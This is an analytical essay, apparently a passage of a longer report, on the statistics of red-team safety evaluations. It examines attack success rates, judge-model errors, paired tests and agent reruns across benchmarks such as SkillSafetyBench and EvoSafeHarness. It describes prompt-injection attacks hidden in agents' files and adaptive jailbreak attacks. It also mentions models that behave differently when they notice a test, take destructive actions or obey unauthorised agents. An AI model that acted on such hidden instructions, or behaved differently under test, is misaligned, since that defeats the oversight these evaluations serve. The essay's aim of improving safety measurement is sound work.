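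Large numbers of attempts are expensive, so some researchers extrapolate from smaller ones. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, describe SABER, a method that fits a curve to how the chance of success varies across prompts. It can use 100 attempts to predict how often at least one of 1,000 would succeed. The prediction depends heavily on the curve's shape near zero, where 100 attempts provide little information. A prompt with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt will probably show no success in 100 attempts, but it has a 63% chance of at least one in 1,000.

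The second condition also fails for the 160 prompts. Each was meant to violate AI providers' usage policies, but some ask harmless questions, such as how to use adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political prompts against OpenAI's policy and found that complying would clearly violate it in one case, arguably would in seven, and clearly would not in two. On a set like this, a candidate that refuses more harmless questions gets a lower ASR and looks safer.

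### A judge that errs more on one system

Even with good prompts and the same counting rule, the judge can create a difference between two equally safe systems. Chouldechova and colleagues show this with a formula. If the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it flags, then

expected measured ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR).

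In their example, two systems both have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured ASRs are still 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The first two rows below give the error rates that these figures imply. The last two show that the same problem could produce the whole difference in the running example.

| System | True ASR | Harmful responses flagged | Safe responses flagged | Measured ASR |
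|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 50% | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Second system | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Baseline | 6% | 90% | 7% | 12% |
| Candidate | 6% | 90% | 1.7% | 7% |

Suppose the baseline declines attacks with long, helpful explanations and the candidate declines them with one-line refusals. A judge could mistake 7% of the explanations for harmful answers but only 1.7% of the refusals. The candidate would then appear about five percentage points safer, even though both systems produce harmful responses equally often.

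Adding runs or attacks makes this problem worse, because it shrinks the standard error without removing the false five-point gap. With the split between item and response noise assumed earlier, the gap is 2.1 standard errors after one run on 200 attacks, 3.6 after ten runs, and 4.1 with unlimited runs. With one run on 2,000 attacks, it is 6.7.

The choice of judge can change which model appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often misclassified a safe behaviour specific to Claude 2.1 as harmful compliance. When the same paper tested one attack on two other Claude models, a rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an attack success rate (ASR) of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, but a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%, reversing the ranking. Other work has found that judge models can favour their own outputs, and that measured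 ASRs fall as responses get longer, possibly because judges make different mistakes on long responses.

A new model or safety policy often changes the style and length of responses, so a developer can't assume that a judge will work as well on the candidate as on the baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system, and their example shows that equal overall accuracy is not enough.

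### Correcting for known judge errors

If the developer knows the judge's two error rates for a system, rearranging the formula gives

true ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For the baseline in the table, it gives (0.12 − 0.07)/(0.90 − 0.07), or 6%. The result for the candidate is also 6%.

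In practice, the developer must estimate the error rates from responses that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. If people check 100 safe responses from each system, errors in the two estimated FPRs alone would give the corrected difference a standard error of about 3.2 points. Adding the sampling error of the attacks raises it to about 4.2 points, compared with 2.3 before the correction. Reducing the 3.2 points to one would take about 1,000 labelled safe responses per system.

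When few attacks succeed, errors in the FPR matter far more than errors in the TPR, because nearly all responses are safe. A one-point error in the FPR changes the baseline's corrected ASR by about 1.1 points, while the same error in the TPR changes it by less than 0.1. The corrected ASR can be negative if the measured rate is below the estimated FPR. A negative value means the judge is too inaccurate to measure an ASR that low.

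For the running example, it would take less work for people to read the 38 responses that the judge flagged. Under the error rates in the table, they would find about 11 harmful responses among the baseline's 24 and about 11 among the candidate's 14, so the apparent improvement would disappear. The readers shouldn't know which system wrote each response, and they should also read a random sample of unflagged responses, in case the judge misses more harm from one system than from the other.

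The developer has to make these corrections before combining repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses and catches 90% of harmful ones, with independent errors. If all ten responses to an attack are safe, the judge still has an 18% chance of flagging at least one, so a perfectly safe system would have an any-of-10 rate of 18%. If all ten are harmful, the judge flags all of them only 35% of the time, so the all-of-10 rate would be too low.

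Correcting the measured attack success rate (ASR) for judge errors also fails if the judge is barely better than guessing. According to Monteuuis and colleagues, Schwinn and colleagues found in 2026 that judge models in adversarial safety tests are on average only slightly better than a coin flip. If a judge flags 55% of harmful responses and 45% of safe ones, the correction multiplies every error in the measured ASR by ten, so the developer needs a better judge.

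### Judge temperature and the ten-verdict rule

Monteuuis and colleagues measured how much the judge's randomness affects the ASR. They used four attacks, five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and two sizes of Llama Guard, a Meta model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. For each attack, they compared the usual rule, which counts one harmful verdict as a success, with a stricter rule that requires ten harmful verdicts out of ten.

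The stricter rule lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 points in all 11 combinations tested. For one attack, the ASR fell from 96% to 80%. When the judge ran at temperature zero, it gave the same verdict all ten times, so the ASR didn't fall. Raising the judge's temperature from zero to 1.0 lowered the ASR by 15 to 54 points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, occurred under the ten-verdict rule.

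The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. Its introduction reports that raising the judge's temperature inflates the single-verdict ASR by up to 54 points, while its results section reports a fall of up to 54 points. A rise is possible in principle, because a judge with random verdicts sometimes flags a response that it would pass at temperature zero. But the only figures given for a 54-point change show a fall, from 86% to 32%, so the results section is more likely to be correct.

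An ASR based on one verdict is an unbiased estimate of how often the judge would call the responses harmful. The ten-verdict rule measures how often the judge would do so ten times in a row, which can't be more often. Because the two rules measure different things, the researchers are not quite right to call single-verdict ASRs inflated. If the judge flags a clearly harmful response 90% of the time, the response gets ten harmful verdicts only 35% of the time, so the ten-verdict rule would usually count it as a failed attack.

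The stricter rule could suit someone who wants to collect only unmistakable successes. For a developer deciding whether to deploy a system, it is dangerous because it makes every system look safer. A majority vote would use the ten verdicts better, since at least six of the ten would be harmful 99.8% of the time. The ten-verdict rule is also little help in judging whether an attack works reliably. The ASR didn't fall with a judge at temperature zero, so the declines came from inconsistent verdicts from the judge, not from the attack failing on later attempts.

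Running a judge at temperature zero makes its verdicts repeatable, but two such judges can still disagree. The larger Llama Guard gave lower attack success rates than the smaller one, and the difference grew with the size of the model under attack, reaching 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. If that pattern is real, the choice of judge would change which model looked safer, as in the example of the two Claude models.

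These results come from a test of only ten prompts, according to the results section, so a flip on one prompt changes the rate by ten percentage points. But the confidence intervals in an appendix are calculated for 5,000 results, from 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each. Ten prompts with five seeds would give 50 results, so those intervals would be about ten times too narrow. Even the 50 results aren't independent, because they reuse the same ten prompts. For eight successes on ten prompts, the 95% Wilson interval is 49% to 94%.

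With so few prompts, chance can explain much of what the paper attributes to its settings. The ASR varied between seeds by up to 20 points in most combinations and by 50 in the worst. If each of ten prompts has a 50% chance of success, the highest and lowest of five runs will differ by about 37 points on average. The researchers also say the attacked model's temperature need not be reported, because changing it moved the ASR by at most 18 points and in no consistent direction. But a test this small can't rule out effects several times larger than the five points in the running example. The effect of the judge's temperature is more credible, because raising it lowered the ASR in every combination and a more random judge should give ten identical verdicts less often.

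### The same agent on the same 60 cases

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SkillSafetyBench*, test coding agents whose user makes a harmless request but whose supporting files contain malicious instructions or code. A program checks the files and logs that the agent leaves behind, so the verdicts contain no random judge noise. (The checks can still be wrong. Two models that reviewed them thought they matched the intended attack in 87% and 96% of cases.)

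The researchers ran one agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, three times on 60 of the benchmark's 155 cases, ten from each of six risk areas.

| Risk area (10 cases each) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced trust in context | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Exceeding authority | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromised execution | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Corrupted outputs | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Memory and audit trails | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Knowledge and supply chain | 4 | 1 | 3 |
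| All successful attacks | 25 | 25 | 29 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that the overall ASR is reasonably stable, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. That is fair for the totals, although an estimate from three runs could easily be several times too low. The individual verdicts are much less stable. The first two runs have the same total, but the absolute differences between their rows add up to 12, so at least 12 of the 60 verdicts flipped. The flip rate for an unchanged system is therefore at least 20%, compared with 11% between the two different systems in the running example.

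Some of these flips may be due to a change in the setup rather than chance, because the first run came from the original evaluation of all 155 cases and the other two were later reruns. The table doesn't show which flips were due to chance.

The researchers also report that in 27 of 30 categories, the number of successes varied by at most one across the three runs. But each category has only two cases, so about 22 categories would do this even if every case had the same 44% chance of success on each run. Sixteen categories had identical counts in all three runs, which is better evidence of stability because only about five would be expected under the same assumption.

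The paper tested a defence that gave the agent extra safety instructions. Successful attacks fell from 25 to 18 of the 60, and fully completed tasks fell from 20 to 15. Two runs of the unchanged agent produced 12 flips. If the defence comparison had at least that many, the drop of seven attacks has a two-sided exact McNemar p-value of 0.09 or more. The drop of five completed tasks can't be significant, because even five flips in one direction and none in the other give a p-value of 0.06. The defence may well reduce attacks at some loss of usefulness, but one run of 60 cases can't establish either effect.

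The apparent improvement also depends on which baseline run is used. Compared with the third run, which had 29 successful attacks, the defence would have prevented 11 attacks instead of seven. Elsewhere the paper gives 23 successful attacks for the same agent and cases. That figure matches none of the three runs and would reduce the improvement to five attacks.

Larger effects are visible even in small samples. In 20 cases where the attack depended on a supporting file, removing the file cut the number of successes from 11.3 to 1. The first figure is an average over three runs of the unmodified cases, which is better practice than using a single run. A drop that large would be significant however the flips were distributed.

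### A new harness around the same model

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, kept the model fixed and measured its attack success rate (ASR) with and without each of five agent harnesses designed for scientific work, the kind of comparison a developer makes when a policy changes. They sent each of 50 harmful chemistry requests three times at a temperature of 0.6. They counted a request as a success if any of the three responses was harmful, and also reported the mean ASR.

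| System and form of request | Mean ASR | Any-of-3 rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone, direct | 1.3% | 2% |
| GPT-5.2 with DrugAgent, direct | 50.0% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna alone, reworded | 26.7% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna with STELLA, reworded | 22.7% | 40% |

DrugAgent makes GPT-5.2 far less safe by both the mean and the any-of-3 rate. The data give no good reason to think that STELLA changed the safety of GPT-5.6-Luna. As Lee and colleagues point out, STELLA appears to make the model safer by the mean and less safe by the any-of-3 rate, but each difference is only four points, which on the any-of-3 rate is a net difference of two requests.

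Many of the paper's other differences are too small to interpret. On 50 requests, the six flips needed for significance are a difference of 12 points. The any-of-3 rates differ by less than 12 points in 43 of the 60 comparisons that used these repeated requests. Another harness, ChemToolAgent, raised GPT-5.2's any-of-3 rate on direct requests from 2% to 20%, and the p-value is at most 0.012 whichever requests succeeded. This would be convincing as a single planned comparison, but it is less so as one of 60. The 70-point rise with DrugAgent would remain significant after any correction for the number of comparisons.

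Comparing the mean with the any-of-3 rate shows whether the same requests succeed each time. GPT-5.5 with STELLA had 4% on both measures for direct requests, so the same two requests must have succeeded in every run. GPT-5.2 with a harness called CACTUS had a mean of 5.3% and an any-of-3 rate of 14% on role-play requests. Its eight successes were spread over seven requests, so a single run would have missed most of the requests that could succeed.

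Three runs can also differ a great deal. GPT-5.2 with DrugAgent had ASRs of 50%, 30% and 26% on the same reworded requests, so a developer who ran the evaluation once could have published any of these figures. However, this configuration was the most variable of the main ones, and most had much smaller standard errors.

Lee and colleagues state that their standard errors do not include uncertainty about the choice of requests or mistakes by the judges. All 50 requests ask for a chemical change that makes a compound more harmful, so the results may not apply to other attacks. All three judges are GPT-5.5 with different instructions, and GPT-5.5 is also one of the four models tested, so the judges might treat its responses more leniently.

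The most striking results come from an adaptive attack, which rewrites each request based on the previous response. It succeeded on 2% of requests against GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% with the harnesses. The researchers ran it only once per system because of the cost. Random variation in the rewrites is unlikely to explain such a large gap across all five harnesses, but nobody has measured how much it contributes.

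### Refusals that change between runs

Lee and colleagues also counted explicit refusals, using a program that looks for typical refusal phrases. GPT-5.2 alone refused 98.7% of the direct harmful requests, with a standard error of 0.7 points across the three runs. GPT-6-Luna alone refused 46%, with a standard error of 5.0 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 8.7 points between single runs.

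The researchers kept only the totals for each run, so these counts can't show how many individual refusals changed. The study also included no harmless requests, so it didn't measure whether a harness makes a model refuse those more often.

Refusal rates are a poor substitute for an ASR, even on harmful requests. Without a harness, GPT-6-Luna refused 46% of direct requests and gave harmful answers to 2.7%. With the DrugAgent harness, it refused only 8.7% but gave harmful answers to 1.3%. Judged by refusals, the harness made the model much less safe, but the ASR gives no evidence of this. Most responses were neither refusals nor successful attacks, perhaps because the model tried to help and failed. Lee and colleagues warn that such failures are unlikely to protect anyone for long, as models improve.

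In 2025, Fraser and colleagues studied how stable safety results are after fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data. According to Monteuuis and colleagues' summary, Fraser's team found surprisingly large variation from random sampling and from trivial changes in procedure, and concluded that evaluators need several runs despite the cost. This applies directly when the candidate is a fine-tuned version of the baseline.

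### Harm on tasks the agent can do

An agent may cause no harm simply because it can't complete the task. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V³AST-Bench*, deal with this by pairing each of 212 risky coding tasks with a harmless twin that requires the same work. They run both members of each pair four times and count a risky task only if the agent completes its twin in all four runs. For n runs, their formula becomes

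ASR over n attempts = (1/|E|) × sum over tasks in E of max(z₁, …, zₙ),

where E is the set of tasks whose twins passed every run, |E| is their number, and z is 1 for a run that caused harm and 0 for one that didn't. The maximum is 1 if any run caused harm. This combines an any-of-n rate for attacks with an all-of-n rate for harmless work. Programs check for harm by examining the files, logs and services afterwards, so there is no judge model.

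Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code harness passed 92.0% of the harmless twins in all four runs and caused harm in at least one run on 20.9% of the tasks that counted. The other 8% of twins failed in one to four runs, so the agent's average failure rate per run on harmless tasks could be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Scores from four runs aren't comparable with scores from one, because more runs can only raise the number of tasks with harm and lower the number of twins that pass every time.

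The rule for choosing tasks can distort comparisons between two systems, because each system's results determine which tasks count toward its score. In the OpenCode harness, the same model passed only 83.5% of the twins. Its ASR there was 23.7% on about 177 tasks, 2.8 points higher than in Claude Code, where about 195 tasks counted. At least 18 tasks therefore count in one score but not the other, enough to move the rate by about nine points. The difference in ASR could come entirely from which tasks each score includes.

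Feng and colleagues avoid this problem in one comparison by using only the tasks that count for both systems. On those tasks, Opus 4.8's ASR was 40.4 points lower than Opus 4.6's for attacks hidden in files and other material, and 20.6 points lower for attacks in the user's own request. A developer should do the same for a baseline and a candidate, and also report how many tasks each system lost, because a candidate that often refuses harmless work could lose many of the tasks on which it would have caused harm. The benchmark doesn't distinguish a harmless twin that the agent refused from one that it tried and failed to complete, so someone would have to read the failed runs to tell them apart.

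### Whether the items can separate a candidate from its baseline

The ASRs in *V³AST-Bench* range from 18.7% to 97.7% across models and harnesses, so its tasks clearly separate weak systems from strong ones, but they may not separate a strong system from its next version. The ASRs of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 differ by 32 points in Claude Code. If 40% of tasks flipped between them, a one-sided test would need about 25 tasks to detect the difference with 80% power. Detecting the five-point drop in the running example takes about 270 attacks if 11% of them flip, and about 500 if 20% flip, the rate between identical runs of the *SkillSafetyBench* agent.

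A benchmark can therefore rank very different models reliably and still miss the changes that matter to a developer. Many items that help rank models can't distinguish two versions of a strong system, because both versions handle them correctly every time. Feng and colleagues tuned their tasks so that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, would usually cause harm on the risky task and complete its twin. This ensures that the tasks work, but it doesn't show where a much stronger model is close to failing.

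The useful items are those on which the chance of an attack succeeding really differs between the two systems. A developer should not simply choose the items that flip most often, because an attack that succeeds half the time on both systems will flip often without showing that either is safer. To find useful items, a developer can adapt the earlier check that used an overcautious version of the baseline. This time, the developer removes a safeguard from the baseline and checks whether the ASR rises by clearly more than it varies between ordinary reruns.

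## How published safety evaluations decide that one system beats another

According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations somebody built, and the claim is only as sound as those evaluations. Taken literally, this definition would count a model as safer if it led by one item in 200, so a reader also needs to know how large the lead was and how much of it could be chance.

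### Comparisons in system cards

Developers publish most of their comparisons in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, some of the tests begin when its researchers find a way in which a model fails. They often build a fixed set of tasks around the failure and run that set on later models to catch regressions. The system cards for GPT-6.2 cover failures such as bypassing an explicit denial, taking destructive actions and obeying unauthorised requests from other agents.

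A fixed test set suits a paired comparison, but it can become outdated. OpenAI warns that an environment one generation of models finds realistic may look artificial to the next, and a model that notices a test may behave differently in it. In one OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the scores were still somewhat useful for ranking. But if a candidate notices tests more readily than the baseline, part of the gap between their scores reflects that difference, and adding more test items won't correct for it.

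Cards also describe small differences with words like "similar", which can cover very different evidence. Suppose a benign pass rate falls from 98% to 97% and 3% of verdicts flip. On 200 prompts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is about 3.0 points, so the failure rate could have risen from 2% to 5%. On 2,000 prompts, the bound is 1.6 points. A reader can tell these cases apart only if the card gives the number of prompts and flips, or an interval for the difference.

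Outside readers have complained that developers draw stronger conclusions than their data support. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that some of the card's reassuring conclusions rest on comparisons that its own findings put in doubt, and that Anthropic paid too little attention to a reported regression in how well the model resists attacks while operating a computer. The paper doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

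Claude Mythos 5.2 scored somewhat higher than earlier models on Anthropic's biology tests, and Anthropic decided that it had not crossed the company's next risk threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. In one measure, graders estimated that reproducing participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Without a threshold fixed beforehand, nobody can say whether that rise was small. These tests measure dangerous capabilities, not attack success rates (ASRs), but choosing a margin after seeing the scores causes the same problem for both. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* complains more broadly that companies usually don't explain why their results indicate safety.

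### EvoSafeHarness: a candidate policy against no defence

*EvoSafeHarness* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail for readers to check its conclusions. The researchers built harnesses that restrict what an agent may do, and compared each with the same model running without a defence. Here, the undefended agent is the baseline and the harness is the candidate policy.

A coding model writes each harness, which combines written safety instructions with code that can block or rewrite the agent's actions. The search works like this:

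1. The coding model proposes a harness after studying earlier failures.
2. A reviewer model that hasn't seen the test tasks looks for rules an attacker could evade by renaming a file or rewording a request, and sends those back for repair.
3. The harness runs on three training tasks, then 12, then 30, unless it does badly early on.
4. When the search budget runs out, the program keeps the harness with the highest score, which is the benign pass rate minus the ASR.

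Li and colleagues ran 15 searches, one for each combination of five models and three domains. They then tested each search's winner on 100 tasks that the search had not used: 30 benign tasks, 35 attacks in the user's own request and 35 attacks hidden in material the agent reads. This follows the earlier advice to confirm a winner on fresh items.

Across the 15 cells, the attack success rate fell from 50.9% to 12.6% for attacks in the user's request and from 40.4% to 7.4% for hidden attacks. The benign pass rate fell from 83.1% to 79.8%. The table converts the published percentages to counts, listing the baseline before the harness.

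| Model and domain | Successful attacks, of 70 | Flips for and against the harness | Exact McNemar p-value | Benign passes, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, files | 7 → 0 | 7 / 0 | 0.016 | 26 → 24 |
| Sonnet 4.6, finance | 2 → 1 | 1 / 0 | 1.00 | 27 → 24 |
| Sonnet 4.6, telecom | 1 → 1 | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 23 → 25 |
| GLM-5, files | 35 → 8 | 27 / 0 | < 0.0001 | 25 → 24 |
| GLM-5, finance | 15 → 7 | 10 / 2 | 0.039 | 23 of 29 → 25 |
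| GLM-5, telecom | 33 → 2 | 31 / 0 | < 0.0001 | 25 → 22 |
| Kimi-K2.5, files | 51 → 13 | 39 / 1 | < 0.0001 | 24 → 21 |
| Kimi-K2.5, finance | 27 → 7 | 22 / 2 | < 0.0001 | 18 → 25 |
| Kimi-K2.5, telecom | 38 → 2 | 37 / 1 | < 0.0001 | 22 → 24 |
| Qwen3.7-plus, files | 53 → 5 | 49 / 1 | < 0.0001 | 26 → 21 |
| Qwen3.7-plus, finance | 42 → 12 | 31 / 1 | < 0.0001 | 28 → 28 |
| Qwen3.7-plus, telecom | 26 → 1 | 25 / 0 | < 0.0001 | 24 → 22 |
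| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, files | 55 → 31 | 26 / 2 | < 0.0001 | 27 → 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, finance | 43 → 14 | 29 / 0 | < 0.0001 | 28 → 25 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, telecom | 51 → 1 | 50 / 0 | < 0.0001 | 27 → 25 |

### The attack results

The harness significantly lowered the attack success rate in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task, but Li and colleagues don't correct for running 15 tests. A Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0033, which 11 combinations meet. The two that would lose significance, Sonnet 4.6 on files and GLM-5 on finance, are also those whose results would weaken most if the attacks were groups of related variants.

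These objections hardly matter for the other 11 cells. A split of 50 flips in one direction and none in the other leaves no reasonable doubt that the harness blocks this kind of attack.

Pooling all the cells gives 385 flips in favour of the harness and 11 against, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸. This calculation assumes that the 1,050 attack results are independent, but they come from 210 attacks, each run against five models. The exact p-value is therefore unreliable, though any sensible correction would leave the conclusion unchanged.

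For Sonnet 4.6 on finance and telecom, the test could not have shown a significant gain even if the harness had blocked every attack, because too few attacks succeeded against the undefended model. Even if the harness lets through no new attacks, it must stop at least six that would otherwise succeed (8.6% of the 70) for a two-sided test to reach significance. Only two succeeded in finance and one in telecom.

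Li and colleagues say the harness holds the ASR at the same floor in these cells. The observed counts match that description, but they don't rule out some harm. In finance, none of the 70 attacks newly succeeded with the harness, which is compatible with the harness causing up to 4.2% of similar attacks to succeed. Since the undefended ASR was 2.9%, a rise of that size would more than double it. Benign passes in finance also fell by three out of 27 with the harness. This evidence gives a developer no good reason to adopt the harness for Sonnet in finance.

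### Thirty benign tasks

The evidence on benign tasks is weaker. Li and colleagues conclude that the modest loss in each cell is within sampling noise because the 95% Wilson intervals with and without the harness overlap in all 15 cells.

With 30 tasks, the intervals overlap unless the pass rates differ greatly. A system that passes 27 has an interval from about 74% to 97%, and one that passes 24 has an interval from about 63% to 90%. If the harness started at 27 passes, it would have to fall to 17 before the intervals separated, so the check can't detect a loss smaller than 33 percentage points from that starting score.

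Checking whether confidence intervals overlap can also miss changes that a paired test would find. Kimi-K2.5's benign passes in finance rose from 18 to 25, and the intervals for those two results overlap. If seven tasks flipped from fail to pass and none flipped the other way, the exact McNemar p-value would be 0.016. The paper reports flips for the attacks but not for the benign tasks, so readers can't run this test.

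Li and colleagues are right that no single benign loss is statistically significant. The largest is a net loss of five tasks, for Qwen3.7-plus on files, and even if no task flipped the other way, the two-sided p-value would be 0.06. But the losses could still be large. For Sonnet 4.6 in finance, even if the three lost passes were the only flips, the one-sided upper bound on the loss would be about 19 points.

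Pooling the results across the five models helps. The harnesses passed 359 of 450 benign tasks and the undefended agents passed 373 of 449, a loss of 3.3 percentage points. The counts imply that at least 39 verdicts flipped between the two. If only those flipped, the standard error is 1.4 points, the loss is significant (p = 0.02) and its upper bound is 5.6 points. If 20% of verdicts flipped, which is plausible for agents, the standard error is 2.1 points, the loss isn't significant (p = 0.12) and its upper bound is 6.8 points. In both cases, the harnesses would fail a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. These calculations treat the results as independent, although the same 90 tasks recur across the models.

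The change varied by domain. On file tasks, all five models passed fewer benign cases, and their combined total fell from 128 of 150 to 114, or 9.3 points. The total rose slightly in finance, mostly because of Kimi-K2.5, and fell slightly in telecom. An unpaired test of the loss on files gives a p-value of 0.04, which is only suggestive because the domain was picked after seeing the results. A developer planning to deploy an agent that handles files should expect a loss closer to nine points than to the average of three.

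A developer would need about 220 benign tasks to have an 80% chance of showing that one harness lowers the score on benign tasks by less than five points, assuming it causes no true loss and 9% of verdicts flip. The 70 attacks per cell were more than most cells needed. On files, 39% of attacks succeeded without the harness for GLM-5 but failed with it, and none did the reverse. With an effect that large, 20 attacks would have had about an 85% chance of giving a significant result.

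### One search and one run per cell

Li and colleagues state that their intervals leave out two sources of randomness, the search for a harness and variation between runs of the same model. Both could be large. In the reruns of unchanged agents described earlier, 11% to 20% of verdicts changed. At those rates, the verdicts on three to six of 30 benign tasks would change with no change to the system, which is as many as most harnesses lost or gained.

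An experiment in the paper's appendix nearly repeats the search. For Kimi-K2.5 on files, Claude Opus 4.8 led the search that produced the main results. The later experiment used Opus 4.8 again but set up the reviewer differently, and it tested its winner on the same kind of held-out split.

| Kimi-K2.5 on files, 100 held-out tasks | Benign pass rate | ASR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main search, with reviewer | 70.0% | 18.6% | 51.4 |
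| Later search, with reviewer | 90.0% | 8.6% | 81.4 |
| Later search, without reviewer | 73.3% | 22.9% | 50.5 |

Li and colleagues compare the last two rows and attribute the 31-point difference to the reviewer. But two searches that both had a reviewer differ by 30 points, and one of them, the main search, did hardly better than the search without a reviewer. The change in the reviewer's set-up may explain some of that gap. With only one search per condition, however, nobody can separate the reviewer's effect from luck. The paper describes these experiments as small controlled studies that don't estimate variation between searches.

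The same doubt applies to its ranking of coding models. Across the three domains, harnesses written by GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 81.4 and those written by Claude Opus 5 averaged 73.0. The two Opus 4.8 searches with a reviewer were further apart, averaging 67.3 and 78.6.

The held-out test directly estimates how a particular harness performs, which is what a developer deploying that harness needs to know. But a developer who plans to run the search on a new model needs to know how good the winning harnesses usually are, and one search per cell gives little idea of how much they vary.

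The paper's claim about attackers who can retry also rests on few tasks. One harness kept the ASR below 18% when an attacker had 16 attempts per task. The published percentages (10.7%, 14.3% and 17.9%) match three, four and five successes on 28 tasks. For five successes in 28, the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 36%, so the true rate could be twice the figure in the abstract.

### Comparisons that reversed on more items

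The reviewer experiment also shows that a comparison can change direction on a larger test. Leaving out the reviewer looked harmless or even helpful on the 30 training tasks that guided the search, but it looked harmful in every domain on the 100 held-out tasks.

| Domain | Score on 30 search tasks, with and without reviewer | Score on 100 held-out tasks, with and without reviewer |
|---|---|---|
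| Finance | 65 and 65 | 69.0 and 50.5 |
| Telecom | 85 and 95 | 85.2 and 76.2 |
| Files | 35 and 45 | 81.4 and 50.5 |

The ten-point leads on the search tasks came from only a few tasks. If the 30 tasks had the same proportions as the full training set, with ten benign requests and 20 attacks, ten points is a difference of one benign request or two attacks. The search had also been optimising on those tasks, so it tended to select misleadingly good scores.

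In telecom, Li and colleagues found that the harness without a reviewer led because of a rule that protected personal data only when the agent used a tool with one of two specific names. More repeats on the search tasks would have confirmed the lead, since the same tool names appeared every time, so different items were needed to expose the weakness.

The reversal on files is stronger evidence than the one in telecom. On files, the 31-point gap on held-out tasks is about 2.7 standard errors, even without pairing. In telecom, the nine-point gap is less than one standard error. Neither the small lead in the search scores nor the small deficit in the held-out scores was distinguishable from zero, so a developer can't use either set of scores to rank the two telecom harnesses.

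A change of judge can reverse a comparison too, as it did for the two Claude models described earlier.

Li and colleagues state a rule for ties. If two harnesses have the same score, the search picks the one with the lower ASR, and if those match too, the one that uses fewer tokens. The rule applies only to exact ties, so a lead of a single task still counts as a win, although it is well within noise on 30 tasks.

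In the search without a reviewer, the tie-break rule kept the wrong harness. The coding model identified that its leading harness blocked certain attacks by filename, and it wrote two more robust versions that judged the effect of an action instead. These versions tied with the leading harness but ran more checks and used more tokens, so the rule rejected them. For a safety system, a better rule would test tied candidates on new attacks before comparing how much computation they use.

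After 12 tasks, Li and colleagues' search drops a harness early only if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its score, relative to no defence, is more than ten points below zero. They call the ten points a non-inferiority margin, but their rule reverses the burden of proof used in a non-inferiority test, because every harness continues unless the data show that it is much worse. This is reasonable in a search, where a later stage can still reject a bad harness, but passing the check is no evidence that a harness is acceptable.

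One of the paper's design lessons also rests on little evidence. The paper reports that adding general safety instructions to a telecom harness for Kimi-K2.5 lowered usefulness by ten points and stopped no additional attacks. The benign pass rate on the search tasks fell from 100% to 90%, a difference of one request if there were ten. Removing the instructions was a reasonable step in a search, but one failed request doesn't show that such instructions make an agent less useful.

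### What the guidance asks for

Official guidance only partly covers this kind of decision. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for testing language models. The draft focuses on capabilities but says that many of its practices also apply to other behaviour. The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes the interpretation of results and even automated refusal tests.

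*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton, describes and criticises the NIST draft. By their account, the draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It separates variation in a model's responses from variation in the choice of items, and warns that a statistical analysis may miss the effects of prompt format and test environment. It also asks evaluators to consider publishing results for each item and to qualify their claims.

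The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They ran 14 models more than 500 times in total, with five runs per task, and found that consistency and other kinds of reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Repeated runs also show whether an agent fails on the same tasks every time, and if it does, a developer can find and fix the cause. The researchers therefore ask evaluators to report how much each task's result varies and not to present a single run as evidence of reliability.

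The advice to run each item five times fits agents and attackers who can retry. When comparing two average attack success rates, adding new items usually helps more than repeating existing ones, so requiring five runs for every evaluation would sometimes waste runs. Five runs are also too few to find rare failures reliably. An attack that succeeds on 12% of attempts would fail all five times in 53% of cases and appear to be blocked.

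The researchers add that errors in a benchmark's answer key distort some measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. When they removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own failures. They also suggest that reliability thresholds should inform deployment, as they do in aviation, but don't propose any numbers.

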